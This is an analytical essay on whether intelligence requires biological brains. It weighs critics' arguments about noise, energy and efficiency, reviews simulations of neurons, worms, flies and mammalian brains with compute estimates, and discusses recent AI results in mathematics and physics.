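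Their description of the brain does apply to intelligence. People solve problems with the same brains that make them conscious, so a full account of human intelligence will probably have to include dendrites, smoothly varying voltages and energy limits. It doesn't follow that every intelligent system needs them. Milinkovic and Aru's reasons for thinking that consciousness might need them concern having a single point of view, separate from the surroundings. For example, they suggest that electric fish tell themselves apart from their environment partly by sending out a pulse and sensing how the surroundings distort the resulting field. This may affect a fish's experience, but a submarine can also detect objects with pulses, and a digital computer can process the echoes.

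Milinkovic and his colleagues measured how closely the brain's large-scale activity is tied to its small-scale activity. The connection was closer in people who were awake than in people in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. But people under these anaesthetics lose both consciousness and the ability to do arithmetic, so the result doesn't show whether the connection matters for consciousness, for intelligence, or only for being awake.

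In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) say they think consciousness and intelligence are separable in principle, but that the features theories associate with consciousness overlap closely with those that general intelligence requires. If they are right, evidence about what one requires would be some evidence about the other. But they call this the most speculative part of their work, and they use it to suggest that more capable AI may be a stronger candidate for consciousness. They don't infer that AI without biological features will stay incapable.

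The energy limit is the least likely of the three features to be necessary for intelligence. Novella doubts that it matters even for consciousness, since an AI might have different physical limits or practically none. A shortage of energy may explain why brains developed as they did, but a machine with plenty of electricity need not develop the same way.

### Copying a noisy signal

The claim that digital machines don't compute the way brains do can mean either that they can't do the brain's kind of processing or only that they do it inefficiently. The evidence for these two claims is very different, though people often confuse them.

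Milinkovic and Aru lean towards the view that digital machines cannot compute the way brains do. They argue that a Turing machine works on separate symbols, step by step, at a single level and closed off from its surroundings, while a brain works in none of these ways. A digital computer can only approximate the continuous change that a brain undergoes.

The main reply is that an approximation can be good enough. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) compares the problem to digital recordings of music. Every analog system is noisy and never behaves exactly the same way twice, so a digital copy doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its rounding errors are smaller than the noise in the original.

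Suppose random noise typically shifts a neuron's voltage by 1% of its range. Only about 100 levels are then worth distinguishing, and seven bits can represent 128. Rounding the voltage to the nearest of these levels changes it by at most 0.4% of the range, and typically by about 0.23%. Independent random errors combine by adding their squares, so the total error is √(1² + 0.23²), or about 1.03%, compared with 1% from the noise alone. Each extra bit halves the rounding error, and computers routinely use 32 or 64 bits.

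A simulation is harder to keep accurate than a recording because it calculates each value from earlier ones, so small errors can grow. But the brain's own noise grows in the same way, and starts out larger. As with the logistic map, rounding might change the exact path without changing the typical behaviour. Milinkovic and Aru could still say that approximating continuity isn't the same as having it, and the difference might matter for consciousness. It is hard to see how it could matter for intelligence, since no ability can reliably depend on differences too small to distinguish from noise.

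The other features don't prevent a digital machine from simulating the brain either. A program can simulate how channels, dendrites and electric fields affect one another. One processor can simulate many parts working at once by updating them in turn. SelfAwarePatterns adds that a running program is a physical arrangement of the hardware, since loading new software changes the state of the computer's memory. Computers are unusual mainly because people can rearrange them so quickly.

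This reply requires the right equations, which seven-bit readings don't provide. It also assumes that the brain contains nothing non-computable of the kind Penrose proposed. If both conditions hold, the three features of biological computation give no reason to think that digital machines can't do the brain's processing.

### The cost of simulating coupled levels

The reply does not refute the claim of inefficiency, because a copy can be accurate enough and still be far too slow or use far too much energy. Coupled levels make this problem worse, because a modeller can't simply leave out small details that affect the large-scale activity, and the fastest process may force the whole simulation to take very short steps.

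The computation needed to simulate a brain grows quickly as the simulation includes more detail. As a hypothetical example, suppose a simulation describes each of the brain's 86 billion neurons with one number and updates it 1,000 times a second. That takes about 10^14 updates for each second of brain activity. If the simulation also has to track ten chemical quantities at each of 1,000 synapses per neuron, and update them 10,000 times a second, it needs nearly 10^19 updates, about 100,000 times as many. Simulating an hour of learning would then take 36 million steps, which have to be computed one after another.

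Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, argued against the idea of superhuman AI on grounds of speed. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) wrote that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory, and that in the real world the difference can be a matter of life and death. He concluded that cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in other materials, and that "the only way" to get a very human-like thought process is to use very human-like wet tissue. He added that the closer such tissue came to a human brain, the more cost-effective it would be to make a human instead.

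Kelly is right that universality doesn't guarantee a useful speed, but that doesn't mean only wet tissue will do. A different material could be slower at some things and still fast enough, or make up for it by being faster at others. He also points out that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only if it leaves something out. Weather models leave out nearly everything about individual air molecules, and they run faster than the weather. Whether a brain simulation could do the same depends on how much of the brain's detail matters for thinking.

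Kelly expects large AI systems running on silicon to be intelligent, with minds unlike ours that can solve problems we can't. He considers this difference their chief advantage.

### How much processing a brain does

How hard a brain is to copy depends partly on how much processing it does, and estimates vary widely. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimated how much information all life on Earth processes. They counted each small molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond, as one operation. By this measure, life performs 10^33 to 10^35 operations a second. One person's cells perform 10^20 to 10^22, about as many as all the world's computers and phones.

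Most of the operations in these figures have nothing to do with thinking, so the figures do not show that computers are far behind. Lloyd and Reilly attribute at most a few per cent of a person's total to the brain, and the rest includes digesting food and repairing cells. A cow scores higher than a person by this measure because it has a larger metabolism. This is information processing in a sense close to the thermodynamic one, which is too broad for a theory of intelligence.

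Even for the brain alone, the number of operations depends on what counts as one. Lloyd and Reilly assume 10^11 neurons that each fire about ten times a second, which makes 10^12 spikes a second. If each neuron has 1,000 synapses, those spikes produce 10^15 signals across synapses. If each signal involves 10,000 molecules, the total is 10^19 molecular events. The highest figure is ten million times the lowest, and we can't tell from physics which one is relevant to intelligence. Lloyd and Reilly favour Deutsch's conjecture that a universal quantum computer could simulate any structure found in nature, and they don't think any of this prevents machines from simulating life.

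Neil Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defined a system's "embodiment factor" as its computing power divided by the rate at which it can communicate. He estimated that a desktop computer performs 10^10 calculations a second and can communicate 10^9 bits a second, which gives a factor of about 10. For a person, he used 10^18 calculations and 100 bits a second, which gives 10^16. By these estimates, people can share only a tiny fraction of what their brains compute.

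Lawrence (2026) expresses the same idea as the time needed to communicate one second's worth of computation.

| | Computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | About 100 billion | A billion billion |
| Bits communicated per minute | Billions | 2,000 |
| Time to communicate one second's computation | 20 minutes | 5 billion years |

The figures are very rough. *Mind and Machine Intelligence* gives 15 billion years for a person, but if each calculation produced a single bit, the numbers in the table would imply just under one billion years. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information throughput of human behaviour at only about 10 bits a second, or 600 a minute. One of its illustrations is the game Twenty Questions, in which a player takes a few seconds to think of a thing, and twenty yes-or-no answers can pick it out from about a million. None of these corrections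 comes close to removing the difference between people and computers.

The figure for the brain's computing power is a bigger problem. Lawrence based it on an estimate of how powerful a computer would have to be to simulate a brain. If digital machines are inefficient at this, the figure overstates the brain's computing power. It also depends on the assumption that a digital machine could simulate a brain at all.

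Lawrence's ratio, the embodiment factor, doesn't depend on what a system is made of, either. A supercomputer that performed 10^18 calculations a second would have the same ratio as a person if its operators let it communicate only 2,000 bits a minute. If slow communication has shaped human intelligence, as Lawrence believes, that is a reason to expect machines to think differently from us, but it doesn't show that any processing requires a brain.

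### The argument from energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that energy undermines substrate independence. Real information processing depends on energy, and how a system obtains and uses energy depends on its material, so he concluded that information processing depends on material too. This is easy to overlook when thinking about Turing machines, because they are mathematical objects that need no energy.

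Thagard's argument relies too heavily on the phrase "depends on". A diesel van and an electric van use energy in different ways, but they can deliver the same parcel. The van's material affects its cost and range, and if the range is too short, the parcel won't arrive. Likewise, an animal whose brain used too much energy would starve, however good its decisions were. Energy needs can make a material useless for a particular purpose, but Thagard's argument doesn't show that they make silicon useless for intelligence. He accepts that they don't make AI impossible.

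A theory of intelligence can even be based on energy without favouring any material. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, a paper from January, starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, whether the bit is in a neuron or a chip. Fagan defines intelligence as

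χ = W / I

where W is the physical work a system brings about towards a goal and I is the amount of information it irreversibly processes in doing so. A system is more intelligent if it achieves more while losing less information. The definition applies equally to cells and silicon, but it has some odd consequences. A simple switch that opened the gates of a dam would apparently score very highly, because processing a single bit would release an enormous amount of useful work. The theory is better evidence that energy and substrate independence are compatible than that intelligence is a kind of efficiency.

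In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta gives a more careful version of the argument from energy. She asks what people could feasibly build, rather than what machines could do in principle. She calls a system practically independent of its material if some formal description accounts for all its known abilities and people could feasibly run that description in a fundamentally different material. An ordinary digital computer meets this definition, but she argues that the brain probably doesn't.

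Her reason is that using a material's own properties saves resources. An arm held either up or down conveys one bit. If observers can distinguish 100 angles, the same arm conveys between six and seven bits. Electronic circuits offer similar savings. Joining two wires adds the currents in them, while a standard digital circuit for adding two seven-bit numbers uses nearly 200 transistors. The analog method needs less hardware but is more easily disturbed by noise. Digital designers accept the extra hardware in exchange for precision and the freedom to reprogram their machines. They also use energy for fans and other cooling to stop heat from interfering with the computation.

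Brains evolved under strong pressure to save energy, but under no pressure to be reprogrammable or to make their computations easy to transfer to another material. Chirimuuta therefore expects brains to use as many of their cells' properties as they can, including chemical signals that most artificial networks leave out. A digital copy would have to calculate all this chemistry, which she thinks would require too many resources to be feasible at the scale of a brain. A human brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster can use 2 megawatts, nearly 120,000 times as much.

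This is a good argument that brains are efficient and hard to copy. It is a weaker argument that intelligence needs a biological brain, because efficiency depends on the task. A person who takes two minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers uses about 2,000 joules of brain energy. A modern chip can do it with less than a billionth of a joule, without copying the person's neurons. The comparison with a computing cluster is also misleading unless both do the same work, since a cluster can serve many people at once.

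Costs also fall over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year. Together with better algorithms, this makes a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper to run each year. They calculate that at this rate, work that costs a billion dollars now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The cost of a simulation that had to reproduce the brain's chemistry in full would fall less, because its designers would have less freedom to switch to cheaper methods. With better hardware alone, the simulation would become about 58 times cheaper over the same ten years, compared with about a million times for the AI workload.

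Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AGI isn't feasible on digital hardware. She means a system that has the full range of human abilities, including consciousness and understanding, and that works by approximating the brain's algorithms. She doesn't rule out an "alien" form of information processing that people might want to call intelligence, and says artificial networks may already have it.

Her conclusion also depends on how much of the brain's detail a copy would need. She acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about this, and cites a highly simplified model of part of the visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She says researchers still need to estimate how much computing power it would take to simulate the chemical signals in a neural circuit. Until they do, nobody can say whether a copy would need more electricity than is available today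 or more energy than any civilisation could supply.

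## How far neurons and brains have been reproduced on computers

Researchers can investigate how much physical detail a copy of a brain would need by building models that leave details out and seeing what goes wrong. They have done this for single neurons, a worm and a fly, and have built much looser models of mouse and human brains.

### Copying a single neuron

The idealised neurons of McCulloch and Pitts fire when enough of their inputs are active. Neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are more complicated. One cell can have thousands of synapses spread over its branches, and signals that arrive close together on a branch can have a much larger effect than they would separately.

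Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured this complexity by finding how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate one such cell. They used an existing simulation of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. The simulation solves thousands of equations to calculate the voltage along the cell's branches. They sent random patterns of signals into the simulated cell and trained networks to predict, from the same signals, whether it would fire in each millisecond.

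A network with seven layers of 128 channels each reproduced the simulated cell well. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, the network gave a higher probability of firing to the first about 99.1% of the time. It also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the original simulation.

The 99.1% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because firing is rare. A cell that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. A network that wrongly predicted a spike in only 0.2% of those silent milliseconds would predict about two false spikes for every real one, though some of them might be close in time to a real spike.

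Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which let current into the cell at synapses. The amount depends on the nearby voltage, so neighbouring signals can strengthen each other. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units copied it just as well. A much simpler model neuron, which only adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, needed only one hidden unit.

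The number of layers needed to imitate a neuron depends partly on the type of network, which weakens the claim, sometimes based on this work, that one neuron is as complicated as a deep neural network. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that four layers do nearly as well as seven. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a different design that matches the same kind of detailed cell model with a few thousand adjustable numbers instead of millions. Beniaguev and colleagues had warned that their network's size was only an upper limit.

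A digital machine can therefore reproduce a very detailed description of a neuron's electrical behaviour. But the simulation leaves out changes in synapse strength and the effects of hormones. Jaeger thinks a neuron's history and surroundings are essential to what it does, and an experiment that uses a simulation as its target can't reveal anything the simulation left out.

### The worm with 302 neurons

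The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published a wiring diagram, or connectome, of its nervous system in 1986. In 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili announced a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain, according to Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains*. A volunteer project called OpenWorm began in 2011, but nobody has yet reproduced everything the worm does.

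One of the most complete attempts to simulate a worm is BAAIWorm, from 2024. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), it simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm senses its surroundings and zigzags towards food, much as a real one does. The modellers checked five of their neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and derived the values for the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms.

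The simulation of the worm remains unfinished mainly because researchers lack measurements. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each synapse affects the next cell, and researchers have recorded the electrical properties of only a small number of the worm's neurons. Computing power is not the obstacle, since ordinary home computers can run these simulations.

Signals also travel outside the wiring. Francesco Randi and his colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded. Across the 23,433 pairs of neurons they measured, signals often didn't go where the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can act this way, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation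 of the worm includes them.

In other respects the worm tolerates much variation. Up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet worms can crawl, find food and learn from experience. An emulation of a typical worm presumably wouldn't have to get every connection right.

Another approach is to train a neural network on recordings of neural activity alone, without modeling the biology. A group led by Quilee Simeon pooled recordings from 284 worms, and their best networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Based on how quickly errors fell as they added data, they estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

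### Predicting what a fly will do

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but in some ways its brain has been easier to model. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million connections, based on the wiring diagram of an adult female. Every model neuron works in the same way. Its voltage starts at −52 millivolts, rises or falls as signals arrive, and drifts back if no more arrive. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other, and the neuron's chemical messenger, as predicted by software, determines whether it excites or inhibits. The modellers tuned only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

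When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread in every run to a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, this happened in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They also tested 106 types of neuron in living flies, using light to switch each type on. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types had the effect, so always guessing "no" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 are better evidence. Across all 164 predictions they tested, including some about how flies groom their antennae, 91%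 were correct, or 84% if these 106 are excluded.

Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that activating them would make a fly less likely to extend its proboscis to feed. Experiments confirmed the prediction.

The model's neurons are silent until something activates them, so it can't represent a cell that works by quietening others that are already active. Shiu and colleagues think this explains some of the model's errors. The model also failed to predict that a cell type called Usnea is needed for feeding. The researchers suspected that Usnea relies on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out, so they suppressed a gene that the cell needs to process neuropeptides. The flies then behaved as if Usnea had been switched off.

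The model covered only the brain, but much of a fly's walking is organised in its nerve cord, the equivalent of our spinal cord. Even headless flies can walk, according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) simulated the nerve cord's wiring and activated the neurons that carry commands down from the brain. The command neuron that produced the strongest rhythm in the leg neurons was already known to make flies walk. They then cut the simulation down to a minimal circuit that could still generate a rhythm. It had three neurons, two that excite others and one that inhibits them.

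In September 2026 researchers published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord. The map covers about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Two months later a team from the Janelia research campus in Virginia presented a model that connects the fly's wiring to a virtual body. They linked each of the 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that when the team prompted the virtual fly to turn left or right, a group of steering neurons became active in a pattern similar to the one in live flies. Activating those neurons directly also made it turn. The wiring alone did not produce these results, because the team also used machine learning.

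### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Machine learning makes such models harder to interpret, because training can produce the right behaviour whatever the wiring. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), John Tuthill and his colleagues demonstrated this by connecting a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly. The worm's network received signals from the fly's body, and they trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. They concluded that the exercise teaches us nothing about either animal.

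The San Francisco company Eon Systems attracted a great deal of attention in March 2026 with a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and then eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company used Shiu's model as the fly's brain and added programs trained to imitate real flies to move the legs. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. The brain model steers the programs through only a handful, and the company chose by hand how much each of these should affect the movement. The company also simulated the visual system, but describes this as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

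Amateurs soon built demonstrations of the male fly's wiring playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the code behind several of them and found that most don't cover the full path from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a game about slicing blocks in time to music, had been overtrained on one song, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw.

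These results count against treating a lifelike virtual animal as evidence that its brain has been emulated. But they don't support the view that intelligent behaviour requires a biological brain, because a program that has almost nothing in common with a fly's nervous system can still make a fly's body walk. If intelligence is a matter of results, the important question is whether programs unlike brains can also do harder tasks, and copying brains can't settle that.

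### Mice and people

Researchers who model a mammal's brain have to invent much more, because nobody has a complete wiring diagram of one. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A whole mouse brain has around 70 million neurons, and images sharp enough to trace them all would take up about an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

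The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, helped build a simulation of the mouse cortex that includes the neurons' branches and the electrical signals along their membranes. Its makers had to infer most of the wiring from statistics about which types of cell tend to connect. Tadashi Yamazaki, who worked on it, called it a technical feat but "only the first step". The simulation shows that a supercomputer can run a model this large and detailed, but not that the model can do anything a mouse can.

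Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion highly simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Nobody could have given the simulation the wiring of a human brain, because the largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. By 2025, people had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells.

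### Estimates of the computing power required

Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ enormously, partly because some are for a machine that performs the same tasks as a brain and others are for a machine that copies how the brain works.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an estimate of the first kind in the 1990s. He calculated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as well as the human retina does. The brain is very roughly 100,000 times larger than the retina's processing tissue, so he multiplied by that and got 10^14 operations a second for the whole brain. The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain uses its tissue about as efficiently as the retina.

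Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, counted signals instead. He assumed that between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and that reproducing the effect of each takes between 1 and 100 operations. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. After comparing several methods, he thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

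The computing power needed to simulate a human brain depends on the level of detail. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a real-time simulation would take about 10^18 operations a second to model the brain as a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 to include the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell, and 10^43 to follow individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simple models need between 0.3 million and 4 million operations a second for each mouse neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need between about 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17, which is lower than Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for spiking neurons. Human neurons probably need more than mouse neurons, since many have more synapses.

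The estimate is much higher if it is based on the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained, which has 9.2 million adjustable numbers. Using each of them once per millisecond takes about 18 billion operations a second, so a copy for every neuron in the brain would need about 1.6 × 10^21. If the smaller design from 2023 has 5,000 adjustable numbers and uses them equally often, the total falls to about 10^18, so a better program for the same neuron lowers the estimate by a factor of nearly 2,000. Both totals are probably too high, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and have only a few inputs.

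| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Scaling up from the retina (Moravec) | 10^14 |
| Signals across synapses (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Simple model neurons, scaled up from the mouse (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| One smaller trained network per neuron | About 10^18 |
| One seven-layer network per neuron (Beniaguev and colleagues) | About 10^21 |
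| Detailed electrical behaviour (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^22 |
| Individual molecules (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^43 |

Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing speed needed to match the brain is 10^15 operations a second. A single leading AI chip can exceed that at low precision, and 100,000 of them can perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Current machines therefore have enough raw speed unless the higher estimates are right. No foreseeable machine could simulate a brain molecule by molecule.

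Memory is a tighter limit than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes. The chip they use for comparison holds 288 gigabytes, so the model would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips that constantly exchange signals. Connections between chips are much slower than calculations within one. Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory and these connections the main hardware problems in simulating mammals' brains.

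### What would support the biological objection

If a simulation behaves wrongly, the biology it leaves out might be the reason. Researchers could add a model of the missing process and see whether the behaviour improves. An improvement would show that the process matters, that brains are more complicated than the modeller thought, and that copying one would take more computation. It would not show that intelligence needs living tissue, because the improved simulation is still a program running on a digital machine.

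Stronger evidence would be a simulation that still behaves wrongly after researchers have added accurate models of every known process, and behaves correctly only when they use the real physical process, for example by connecting the program to living cells. They would still have to rule out errors in their equations or measurements. A process that a computer could simulate only with an unattainable amount of computing power would support Chirimuuta's more modest claim about what is feasible.

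No experiment has found either. The closest candidates are neuropeptides and the other chemical signals that bypass synapses. They change how signals travel through the worm and probably explain why the fly model was wrong about Usnea. But neither case is evidence against digital machines, because the models that failed didn't include these signals. Much the same applies to the electric fields that Milinkovic and Aru emphasise, which the fly model also leaves out.

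The lack of such evidence would mean more if researchers had looked harder for it. No simulation of any animal includes all the processes that might matter, and no one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, so there is no complete record to compare a simulation with. In 2023 Gal Haspel and his colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to find out how each one responds to its inputs, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built from those measurements still behaved wrongly, a lack of computing power would be a very unlikely explanation.

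## What the abilities of current AI systems show

Copies of brains can't yet settle whether intelligence needs biology, because every copy leaves something out. But some of the critics' arguments also imply that there are things no digital computer could do, and researchers can test those arguments directly by checking whether AI systems can do them, even if the systems don't resemble brains.

### Insight in mathematics

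Roli and colleagues argue that even mathematics, one of the most rule-based things people do, takes more than an algorithm. They say Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, depended on insights that were "not algorithmic". If great theorems require insight and no algorithm can have any, programs should fail to prove them, though Roli and colleagues don't say so outright. AI models are a fair test of this because they run on ordinary digital computers.

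In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that the work took 11 days with limited human guidance, although people had expected it to take years. This is weak evidence about insight, because Wiles had found the proof thirty years earlier and Claude only had to translate it and fill in the details.

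A better test came a month later, with a problem called 3-SAT. It starts with n statements, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention up to three statements, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to find out whether any choice of true and false meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 statements. Faster methods existed, but their exponents still grew in proportion to n. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method could avoid this. Researchers had based many other results on that hypothesis.

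*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. If the exponent were √n, for example, a problem with 10,000 variables would take about 2^100 steps, compared with 2^10,000 for trying every combination of values.

An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. It wrote 14 million tokens, or word pieces, roughly the length of a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The website that hosts the paper requires contributors to state how much of it they understand, and they answered "some parts". An OpenAI model independently reached a similar result.

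People had posed the problem and developed the theory around it, and the paper cites 92 earlier works. But Wiles also worked on someone else's problem and used other people's theorems. Roli and colleagues could reply that finding the algorithm must not have required insight. If so, a machine can overturn a long-standing assumption of computer science without insight, and it is hard to see what lacking insight would prevent it from doing.

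### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, it limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the formula can't be wrong by more than about 550 there.

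Claude first attempted the problem in the summer of 2026 and failed, but it produced a new partial result about how many of the zeros obey the hypothesis. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 subordinate copies of itself check its approaches. The people in charge did little more than tell it to "believe in itself" and "keep going". Anthropic says Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Failing so many times before succeeding sounds rather like Wiles's account of stumbling around in dark rooms. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from these approaches to the full hypothesis, and the proof that followed in November seems to have come from different ideas.

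Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released that proof on 20 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of who did what. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's argument for such a version uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point. For example, (x − 2)³ has a triple zero at 2, which differentiating reveals because the first two derivatives are also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't carry over to them directly.

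Alpöge chose the direction. He set out to combine two quite different ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to a full-scale setting that resembled it. This led them to look at chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, as a substitute for multiplicity. Claude then suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over prime powers up to X, which means a thousand lifts if X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says that Claude made dozens of comparable suggestions and that it "far outpaced" him "near the finish line".

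The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it, and several independent programs had checked it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that the proof is correct and proves the right statement. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that separate checks of all 175,187 files found no errors.

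Understanding the proof is taking longer. One expert complained to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". Rubinstein's draft explanation is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove, although the Lean version is complete.

Some people think others have concluded too much from the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says current AI could not have achieved it alone, since an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years. Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which had few uses outside chess.

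Marcus is right about the guidance, and Quanta Magazine notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide. The 3-SAT algorithm is therefore better evidence of what a machine can do by itself, even though the Riemann hypothesis is more famous. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing. Deep Blue could only play chess, and its programmers had built in a lot of chess knowledge. Nobody gave Claude a method for solving 3-SAT faster, and models of the same kind also write software and translate languages.

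It is still unclear how original the proof is. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks it is still too long and rough for anyone to say. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said he was fairly sure the problem would need either new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Either sounds like what Roli and colleagues mean by an insight. Williams reports that Tao also speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Alpöge says one of his two starting ideas was "new and shocking", but two days after the announcement Marcus had heard of no new techniques.

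### Physics calculations and long software tasks

New physics problems test Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines can't cope with anything missing from their training data. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave AI agents 50 research calculations in theoretical physics with unpublished solutions. A typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained mistakes.

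The test had only 50 problems, so the model's true success rate on calculations like these could be as low as about 89%. Even that would be far too high for a system that only repeats what it has seen. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the new problems could be solved with known methods. This is probably true of many of the calculations, but most of physicists' daily work also consists of applying known methods to new problems.

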